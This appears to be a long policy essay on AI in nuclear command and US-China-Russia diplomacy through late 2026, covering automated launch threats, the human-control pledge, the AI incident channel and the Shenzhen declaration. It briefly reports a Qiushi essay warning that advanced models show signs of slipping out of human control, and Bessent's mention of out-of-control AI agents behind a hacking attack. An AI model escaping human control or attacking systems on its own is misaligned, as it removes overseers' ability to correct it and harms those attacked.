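A government might also automate a nuclear launch to frighten an opponent. The argument comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might make an otherwise suicidal threat believable.

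Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on the British public and members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin retains control over the launch decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

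In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary one. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

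The 117 members of Parliament read both versions and thought nuclear use about equally likely in each, at 39.1 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the ordinary one. Yet support for defying the automated threat was about 9 percentage points lower, a difference of roughly ten members. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, or found it easier to justify backing down from one. This is modest evidence from a single sample, and American or Chinese leaders might respond differently in a crisis over Taiwan.

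Everyone in the scenario was told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this without revealing how to disable the system. And if the threat were real, a false alarm could start the war with nobody in Petrov's position to question it.

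## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

By early December 2026 the United States and China had signed nothing that limits AI in their nuclear forces. They had made three political commitments, which either government could drop without breaking a treaty: a pledge from November 2024 that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a plan from September 2026 for a channel to report serious AI incidents, and a promise from November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks together with Russia. Each government published its own summary of what the leaders had agreed in the first two, and the wording sometimes differs.

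### The talks of 2023 and 2024

When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, strategic communication with Beijing had almost entirely broken down, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of the period (2026). Nearly three years passed before American and Chinese officials met in Washington, on 6 November 2023, to discuss nuclear arms control. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and for practical steps to reduce risks. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments have not held another on the subject.

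Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco nine days later. They agreed to start government talks on AI and to reopen military channels that China had cut in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the think tank Brookings, calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done.

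Chhabra said the following month that China did not accept the American position on AI and nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during the Geneva talks Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. This is one side's account of a closed meeting, and it does not specify which limits the Americans had asked for.

In July 2024 China suspended the nuclear talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. This broke no agreement, because the November 2023 meeting had not obliged either side to hold another. The suspension covered arms control and non-proliferation, and the two leaders still made a statement about AI and nuclear weapons four months later.

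### The human-control pledge

Biden and Xi made that statement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Foreign Ministry included the same commitment in its own summary, so both governments clearly accepted it. The leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

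The pledge is the only commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that both governments have published in matching words. If Chhabra's account of Geneva is right, Xi had moved in six months from rejecting limits to accepting at least one. But accepting it meant giving up little, since there was no public sign that either country planned to let a machine order a launch. The leaders did not define "human control" or provide for verification, and the pledge does not cover the software that would shape what a president hears about an attack.

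Biden left office two months later. The United States and China held no official talks devoted to AI for the first 20 months of Donald Trump's second term.

### Testing allegations and American proposals in early 2026

In January 2026 Trump said he would seek arms control negotiations with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin (Davenport, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, 2026). On 6 February, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the worldwide monitoring network for the nuclear test-ban treaty said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged 2020 test. That does not settle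 the dispute, because the network can miss a very small explosion, especially one in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

American and Chinese officials have since discussed the allegations privately on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association does not name the officials or report any result, but the meetings show that the two governments could discuss a specific nuclear complaint while their formal arms control talks remained suspended.

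A wider American offer also covered nuclear testing. On 29 April, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that Washington had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. He did not list AI among the subjects. Yeaw said the United States had also made proposals within the group of five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Davenport reports that diplomats could not confirm that the United States had delivered anything in writing.

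### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and told reporters on the flight home that the two had discussed "denuclearization". He described Xi's response as very positive but added, "I don't want to say anybody committed". He did not explain what the proposal contained, but he rejected a reporter's suggestion that it would extend New START and include China.

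In the Chinese account of the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an understanding to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" but did not mention nuclear arms control. The White House repeated the phrase two days later. In arms control, "strategic stability" usually refers to the nuclear balance. Davenport reads the Chinese phrase as a description of the whole relationship, including politics and trade, so the White House did not commit China to nuclear talks by adopting it.

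Xi also raised arms sales to Taiwan, the issue over which China had suspended talks in 2024. Trump was then holding back a package of air and missile defence weapons, worth $14 billion according to Reuters, and told Fox News that whether it went ahead "depends on China".

The summit's clearest result for AI was an agreement to start talks between the two governments (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The two sides spent the summer arranging the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

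### The Washington summit and its two texts

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. They agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI with an emergency line for AI safety incidents. In a CNBC interview reported in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to work out a shared understanding of the main dangers, and named out-of-control AI agents and non-state groups, including those that carry out cyberattacks. He gave the example of a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed it on OpenAI's managers rather than on the agents that carried it out.

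Bessent and He Lifeng handle economic policy, and none of the dangers Bessent named involves a nuclear command system. The 2024 talks in Geneva dealt much more directly with military AI.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published its own list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main American wording. Both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

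| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
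| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no mention of a new name |
| Military crisis communications | Faster work, according to CBS News | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" |

The two accounts match on nearly everything except the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. Nothing in either text suggests that the governments meant different things, but the difference in wording could matter if someone later argued that the channel covered only the most advanced models.

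Both texts leave out the same practical details. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. A false warning of a missile attack, if an AI program gave one, would seem to qualify, but a government might hesitate to report such a fault to the country it was monitoring. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons in connection with AI.

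The Chinese list mentions the military memorandum separately, after the eight numbered results, in a closing paragraph that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. The two militaries promised only to conclude a document on "crisis communication and prevention" and published no terms. For a war over Taiwan, the memorandum may be the more useful of the two projects because it would cover the forces most likely to encounter each other.

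American officials soon set limits on the AI talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because they might end the United States' lead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

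### The Shenzhen declaration

In early November a more ambitious agreement seemed possible. On 11 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating over AI in the nuclear sphere (Коммерсантъ, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ*, 2026). Unnamed sources said the three countries wanted an agreement to control the use of AI in this area in time for a possible meeting of their presidents at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Kommersant also reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed putting it on the agenda.

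Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time that the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. They issued a joint declaration, so here a single agreed text exists, and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. It is less than a page long. The introduction commits the leaders to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", and four numbered points follow:

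1. The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. The International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and the immunity of state officials deserves respect.
4. A nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

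The declaration does not mention AI, nuclear testing, Taiwan, or the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The leaders set no date, agenda or level of seniority for the nuclear dialogue, and they agreed to no weapons limits or verification arrangements. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

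The lack of an agreement on AI could mean that the negotiations failed, that they will continue in the new dialogue, or that the unnamed sources overstated the progress made. Putin told the other leaders that Russia was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). That subject is broader than nuclear command, and the leaders left it out of the declaration too.

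The sentence about nuclear war is also old. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The promise of a dialogue between the three countries is new. Washington broke off its stability talks with Moscow after the invasion, and its nuclear talks with Beijing lapsed after a single meeting, so even a modest three-way discussion would restore contacts the United States had lost with both. Reuters quotes Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, who welcomed the sentence but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

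China has long said it will not join arms control with the United States or Russia until they make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals. In his opening remarks in Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, which is standard Chinese policy, but did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association pointed out the omission, which may be a change in China's position.

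China may not have given up the demand. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese respond to requests to stop building by asking whether the United States will cut 2,000 weapons. Cutting that many would leave the American stockpile at about 1,700 warheads, still more than twice China's 620. Trump called such a reduction "a hard thing." The figure may have been a loose paraphrase, but it suggests that Beijing was still privately asking for large American cuts. Xi may have left the condition out of his speech because it was awkward to raise while celebrating the summit.

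Xi also urged the three countries to set up ways to communicate in a crisis, so that "misjudgments occur less". Wang Yi said officials would continue to coordinate at the working level. Neither gave a date for the first meeting.

### AI at the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi also met separately on 19 November. Bessent had expected the visit to advance the new AI dialogue. He said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". The channel was meant to let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

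The basic arrangements were still missing a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, described the session as still to come. Public statements did not specify what would happen after an alert or who would staff the channel, which would be of little use in a crisis if nobody had orders to answer it.

On 20 November, after returning from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview but gives no date, attendance or outcome for a session of the AI dialogue. Trump described the results more vaguely, saying that both leaders thought it was good to have guardrails for AI.

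As Bessent describes it, this understanding is much broader than the 2024 pledge because it would apply to conventional as well as nuclear attacks. An American or Chinese program could not start bombing missile bases on its own, for example. But requiring people to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control". An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the attack, but in the nuclear case that would fall short of the 2024 pledge. Bessent also described the understanding's scope in two ways in a single sentence, first as "any military decisions" that the technology makes and then as only "major military actions". A defensive system that fires at a boat might fall under the first description but not the second.

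The evidence for the new understanding is also weaker. Both governments published the 2024 pledge, but the new understanding rests on an American treasury secretary's spoken account of a private conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

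## Why the two governments have not agreed on limits

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but accepted no limits on their weapons. Fear of cheating explains only part of this. A country that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere, and any violation would soon be found. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse such inspections because of what else the inspectors would see.

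### Inspections that help an attacker

An arms control agreement has to be open enough to expose cheating, but not so open that the inspecting country gains a large military advantage. Coe and Vaynman treat these requirements as a lower and an upper limit on the chance of detecting a violation. The lowest chance that deters cheating depends on how quickly a country could secretly build the forbidden weapons and how much they would matter. A total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer inspection than a limit of 100, for example, because a few hidden warheads matter more when the other side has none. The highest chance the inspected country can safely allow depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn near the weapons. If deterring cheating takes a higher chance of detection than is safe, no agreement will last, even though both countries would save money by having one.

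Suppose a country has 40 mobile missile launchers and 400 tunnels. Only 60 of the tunnels can hold a launcher, and the rest are dummies. A larger rival has 100 warheads, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher in the tunnel it hits. The rival cannot tell the tunnels apart, so it aims at 100 of them at random. On average, ten of those tunnels contain a launcher and the strike destroys nine launchers, which leaves 31 for retaliation.

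The two countries then agree on a limit of 40 launchers. Every permitted launcher carries a tag, and inspectors may open 100 tunnels a year. If the smaller country hid ten extra launchers in ten different tunnels, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them that year. But they would also learn which tunnels are dummies. If they open a different 100 each year, the expected result of an attack changes like this:

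| Years of inspection | Usable tunnels the rival knows about | Launchers that survive an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 1 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 | 30 | 16 |
| 3 | 45 | 8 |
| 4 | 60 | about 2 |

Moving the launchers after each visit would not help much, because the tunnels stay where they are. Allowing only ten visits a year would reveal far less, but ten illegal launchers would then have a 77 per cent chance of going undetected. The smaller country therefore has good reason to refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat. Its rival may be sincere too, but nobody can guarantee that a later president would not use a map of the tunnels during a war.

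The United States, which has the larger arsenal, would risk much less from inspections than China. Inspectors who counted the missiles in American silos would learn nothing new about where the silos are, and they could not track American submarines. Weisiger makes a similar point in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* about South Asia and the Middle East, where small forces would make it harder to combine monitoring with security.

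Iraq shows how serious this problem can be. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government did this because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Without those inspections, Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003.

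China's inspection record also fits the argument. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. Civilian chemical plants hold few military secrets, so China risks little by opening them to inspectors.

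The danger of inspections explains only part of the disagreement. China's silos can already be counted from satellite images, and notifying another country of a missile test does not reveal the location of mobile launchers. China has signed an agreement to notify Russia of such launches but has been reluctant to discuss similar measures with the United States.

### China's case for waiting

In the white paper, Beijing calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable and legally binding. It says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Beijing does not say how small the American and Russian arsenals would have to be, so Washington cannot know what would lead China to join.

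China also argues that transparency should be voluntary and that, in present conditions, openness about "intentions and policies" matters more than openness about numbers. By this standard, a no-first-use pledge is already a form of transparency. China proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states in 1994 and returned to the idea in July 2024. Such a treaty would require no inspections, which suits a country with a small force to hide but would give American planners little reassurance. Even inspectors who can count launchers could not confirm that a leader would keep the pledge if an invasion of Taiwan were failing.

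*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025, *International Security*) traces these positions to China's history as the weaker nuclear power. Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to bring China into a treaty limiting nuclear tests before China had tested a weapon. By the time China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Many in Beijing concluded that the superpowers ban an activity once they have finished with it, according to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025).

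On this view, China should first build a reliable ability to retaliate, keeping its capabilities secret in the meantime, and reassure its rivals later. Washington and Moscow learned a different lesson from the Cold War, when each feared a surprise attack and saw an interest in calming the other. Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks China should now adopt more of that outlook. But Wu does not expect Chinese strategists to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. Wu wants the United States to help by restraining its offensive and defensive weapons.

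If Wu is right, China should become easier to negotiate with as its arsenal grows. Another Chinese study, *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定* ("Arms control and global strategic stability in great-power competition"), also predicts that China will find it hard to stay out of arms control altogether. So far, China has shown little sign of moving toward talks. Its arsenal has grown quickly, but Liang reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon still saw "no appetite" for them in Beijing. Wu would answer that American sensors and missile defences are improving too, so Chinese officials may feel no safer. This is plausible but hard to test, because Beijing has never said how many surviving weapons would be enough.

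### The argument in Washington

American officials and analysts disagree about what to ask of China. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. After New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes Beijing, and Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the United States and Russia worked on a successor. Colby has described talks with China as still "realistic", according to Defense Daily's *Colby*. The argument for including China is that a treaty with Russia alone could leave the United States unable to respond to the growth of China's arsenal. But by December 2026 the administration was not negotiating with either country, and its demand had not produced any limits.

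Other Americans want a larger nuclear force before agreeing to limits. They fear fighting China and Russia at the same time, or fighting one while the other waits for its chance. Lyons (2026) argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that replacing old weapons with new ones of the same kind will not be enough to deter two major nuclear rivals. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on its silo missiles. Opponents expect Russia and China to increase their own forces in response.

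Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), proposes that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states freeze the size of their forces now and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia negotiate cuts. A freeze would stop the competition from getting worse, but it would hold China at about one-sixth of the American stockpile and leave many of its new silos empty. A Chinese official who remembers the test ban could see the freeze as another rule that the stronger powers wrote after finishing their own build-up.

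Colby's remarks in Omaha on 5 August 2026 do not fully fit any of these positions. He said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) describes this as close to accepting mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country could prevent the other from devastating it. Washington has traditionally refused Chinese requests to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. NBC also reported that the new strategy would put less weight on damage limitation.

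The Arms Control Association sees an opportunity in this part of the plan. If the United States no longer tried to destroy every Chinese missile, it would need fewer strategic warheads as China's force grew, and China would have less reason to fear a first strike. But the association asks whether the plan's emphasis on tactical weapons means Washington will come to depend on threats to start a nuclear war in regional conflicts. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, says the aim is to make adversaries less willing to use their own regional weapons.

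Beijing has little reason to count on the reassuring part of the policy, because the Pentagon had not published it, some Republicans in Congress want nuclear superiority, and work on Golden Dome continues.

### Three explanations for China's build-up

Zhang argues that China is building up its nuclear force because its main adversary has changed. In the 1980s China planned its force to deter the Soviet Union, and once it could retaliate against Soviet cities it stopped building weapons and producing nuclear material for them. That force could barely reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and they decided the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. In Zhang's account, they still wanted a dependable ability to strike back, but now against an enemy with much better sensors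 and defences.

Some American officials and analysts think China is seeking parity, meaning a force roughly equal to the American one. Others think it wants cover for action against Taiwan, since a president might hesitate to defend the island against an opponent with hundreds of missiles that can hit American cities. The Pentagon also alleges that China is seeking low-yield warheads, which could serve in a limited war. The same weapons could serve more than one purpose, but the three explanations predict different behaviour:

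| Evidence | If the aim is survival | If the aim is parity | If the aim is cover over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the arsenal | Growth slows once enough weapons would survive | Growth continues towards the American total | Growth could stop at any level that deters intervention |
| Production of new nuclear material | Limited | Large, because current stocks cover only about 1,000 warheads | Limited |
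| Types of weapon | Mobile launchers, submarines, missiles that evade defences | More of every long-range type | Accurate, low-yield regional weapons |
| Exercises | Hiding, absorbing an attack, retaliating | Little to distinguish them | Nuclear signals rehearsed alongside an invasion or blockade |
| Response to American limits on missile defence | Slower growth | Little change | Little change |

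Present evidence best supports Zhang's account of how the build-up began. China stopped building once before, and in 2021 it reportedly tested a weapon that enters orbit for part of its flight, which could help it get around missile defences. The silos are easy to find, but they may still help the force survive, because attacking all 320 with two warheads each would use 640 American warheads, more than a third of those now deployed. But a country seeking parity would also want those silos, and if the Pentagon is right about low-yield warheads, those warheads would point more to a regional war plan than to simple retaliation. Golden Dome cannot have caused the original decision, because Trump ordered it about a decade later, but it could well affect how far the build-up goes.

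The dispute matters because each explanation calls for a different American offer. If China is mainly worried about survival, limits on missile defence and counterforce might persuade it to stop its buildup. If it wants parity or freedom to act against Taiwan, the same limits would give up an American advantage without getting anything in return. The best test would be for Washington to offer some restraint it could reverse and watch whether construction slows, but silos and submarines take years to build, so the answer would come late. Even a force built for survival can frighten an American president. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate design, as an increasing influence on the relationship.

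### Taiwan arms sales as a bargaining issue

China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump has since called the sales "a very good negotiating chip". In September 2026 a White House review was still holding up an arms package that Trump had delayed in May, according to Harding's *Xi Comes to Washington* (Heritage Foundation, 2026).

Delaying the weapons in exchange for nuclear talks has some logic, because Beijing places little value on the talks in themselves and the delay is one of the few things Washington could offer that Xi clearly wants. But the trade would be uneven, because Taiwan would immediately go without air and missile defences while the United States would receive only meetings, which China could cancel after the next sale. Harding wants arms sales to depend on Taiwan's security needs and American law, not on any bargain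 with Beijing. That would prevent Washington from trading away Taiwan's defences for an agreement, but China could still break off talks whenever a sale goes ahead.

### Why AI makes agreement harder

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) explains that Chinese analysts see American AI as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, because it could improve American surveillance and missile defence. China might therefore gain more from limits on some American software than from modest cuts in warheads. Yet its own armed forces are racing to adopt AI, which many Chinese strategists see as a chance for "overtaking on a curve", or passing the leader while the technology is changing. A limit agreed now might stop China from catching up.

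The leading country has its own reasons to wait. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) starts from the fact that countries keep new military technology secret to prevent rivals from copying it. Secrecy on both sides also stops the leader from seeing how close its rivals are. Suppose a new system is worth 10 a year to a country that has it alone, and −4 a year once a rival has it too. Over ten years, a five-year lead is worth 30 (50 − 20), so the leader should reject a ban, but a two-year lead is worth −12 (20 − 32), so it should want one. A leader that cannot tell which lead it has may wait to find out, and by then both countries may have deployed the system.

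Canfil finds that early limits on weapons appeal mainly to leaders who suspect their advantage will be brief. The evidence covers weather weapons, systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and agreements since 1850 that limited weapons in advance. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Canfil's later article *The Opacity Trap* (2026) for the related point that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new. But the institute thinks people often overstate this obstacle. Armed forces take years to absorb new software, so an agreement about how they use AI could stay relevant for longer than any particular model.

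*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a country's power, which is a reason both to compete and to seek limits.

Controls on computer chips sharpen the competition. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Congress is considering tighter rules. Harding argues that more exports would help China's military and intelligence services, and cites an estimate that Washington has only 24 to 36 months to prepare before a shortage of computing power stops holding back Chinese AI. In the white paper, Beijing complains that a few countries use national security as a pretext for restricting others' technology. Americans who believe the estimate have reason to use the time to pull ahead. Chinese officials may see proposed AI limits as another way to keep China behind.

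American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI models. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American companies might fear that sharing their safety tests with China would reveal how their models work. Harding doubts that AI guardrails will constrain China unless someone can verify and enforce them, but verification would require some of the openness that both sides resist, and inspecting software would be harder than counting missile launchers.

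Officials in both countries share some fears about AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that a runaway increase in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. That month Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", but only if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). An incident channel meets that condition because it takes no capability away from either country, but a limit on software that finds missile launchers would not, at least for whichever country thought it was ahead. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's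 *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

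## How the wars in Ukraine and Gaza affect US–China restraint

All US–China talks on nuclear weapons and AI since 2023 have taken place during Russia's war in Ukraine, and the early rounds also took place during Israel's war in Gaza. Washington and Beijing disagree about both wars. The wars could make restraint less likely by souring diplomacy, weakening trust in how other countries handle nuclear danger, or convincing both militaries that they need more AI. There is little sign of lasting harm to US–China diplomacy, but the effect on the two militaries is easier to see.

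### Disputes over Russia and Gaza

The US–China dispute over Ukraine is mostly about trade. China has never condemned Russia's 2022 invasion, and its trade with Russia grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023, according to Chinese customs figures. American officials complain more about the parts and machines that Russian arms factories need than about finished weapons. In the spring of 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that China supplied about 70 per cent of Russia's imported machine tools and 90 per cent of its imported microelectronics. Washington has put sanctions on many Chinese companies for supplying such goods. Beijing calls the trade normal and says it does not arm either side.

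The United States and China opposed each other on Gaza at the UN Security Council. The United States vetoed several ceasefire resolutions that China supported, and China and Russia vetoed American drafts in October 2023 and March 2024. Their differences later narrowed. China voted for an American ceasefire resolution in June 2024, and in November 2025 it abstained instead of vetoing a resolution endorsing Trump's plan for Gaza.

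If these disputes were blocking talks, the talks should have stopped when the disputes flared up. Mostly they did not:

| What happened | What the two governments did next |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2023: China and Russia veto an American resolution on Gaza | 6 November 2023: nuclear arms control talks in Washington |
| 1 May 2024: the United States sanctions about 20 companies in China and Hong Kong over supplies to Russia | 14 May 2024: AI talks in Geneva |
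| June 2024: the United States approves two arms sales to Taiwan | July 2024: China suspends the nuclear talks |
| 17 October 2024: the United States sanctions two Chinese companies for helping Russia make attack drones | 16 November 2024: the human-control pledge |
| 28 February 2026: the United States and Israel attack Iran | May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start AI talks |

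The dates don't rule out a less visible effect. The Geneva talks achieved little, and anger over the sanctions may have been one reason. But neither government has publicly blamed the wars in Ukraine or Gaza for ending nuclear or AI talks, and China cited US arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended the nuclear talks. Its spokesman said that it would keep communicating only if the United States respected China's "core interests", according to Liang (2024) in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. One of the June sales to Taiwan was a $360 million package of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target.

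Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial meetings. Russia may also have set an example for Beijing during the Ukraine war. Moscow had already refused to discuss arms control while the United States was arming Ukraine, and American officials accused China of following Russia's lead, as DW reported in *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

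The Iran war was a harder test, because American forces were bombing a country that sold most of its exported oil to China. Trump and Xi still met three times during 2026. In Shenzhen they largely kept the wars out of the text. Trump and Putin mentioned Ukraine in public that day but Xi did not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi shared an interest in getting oil through the Strait of Hormuz.

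### The damage to US–Russian arms control

The Ukraine war did far more harm to arms control between Washington and Moscow. The Arms Control Association reports that the Biden administration held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability before the invasion, then broke off the talks. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukrainian drones strike Russian bomber bases and called it absurd to let American inspectors into such places. Inspectors can learn things that help an attacker, and Putin could point to attacks that had already happened. Perry World House lists the war and American worries about China's build-up among the main obstacles to extending New START.

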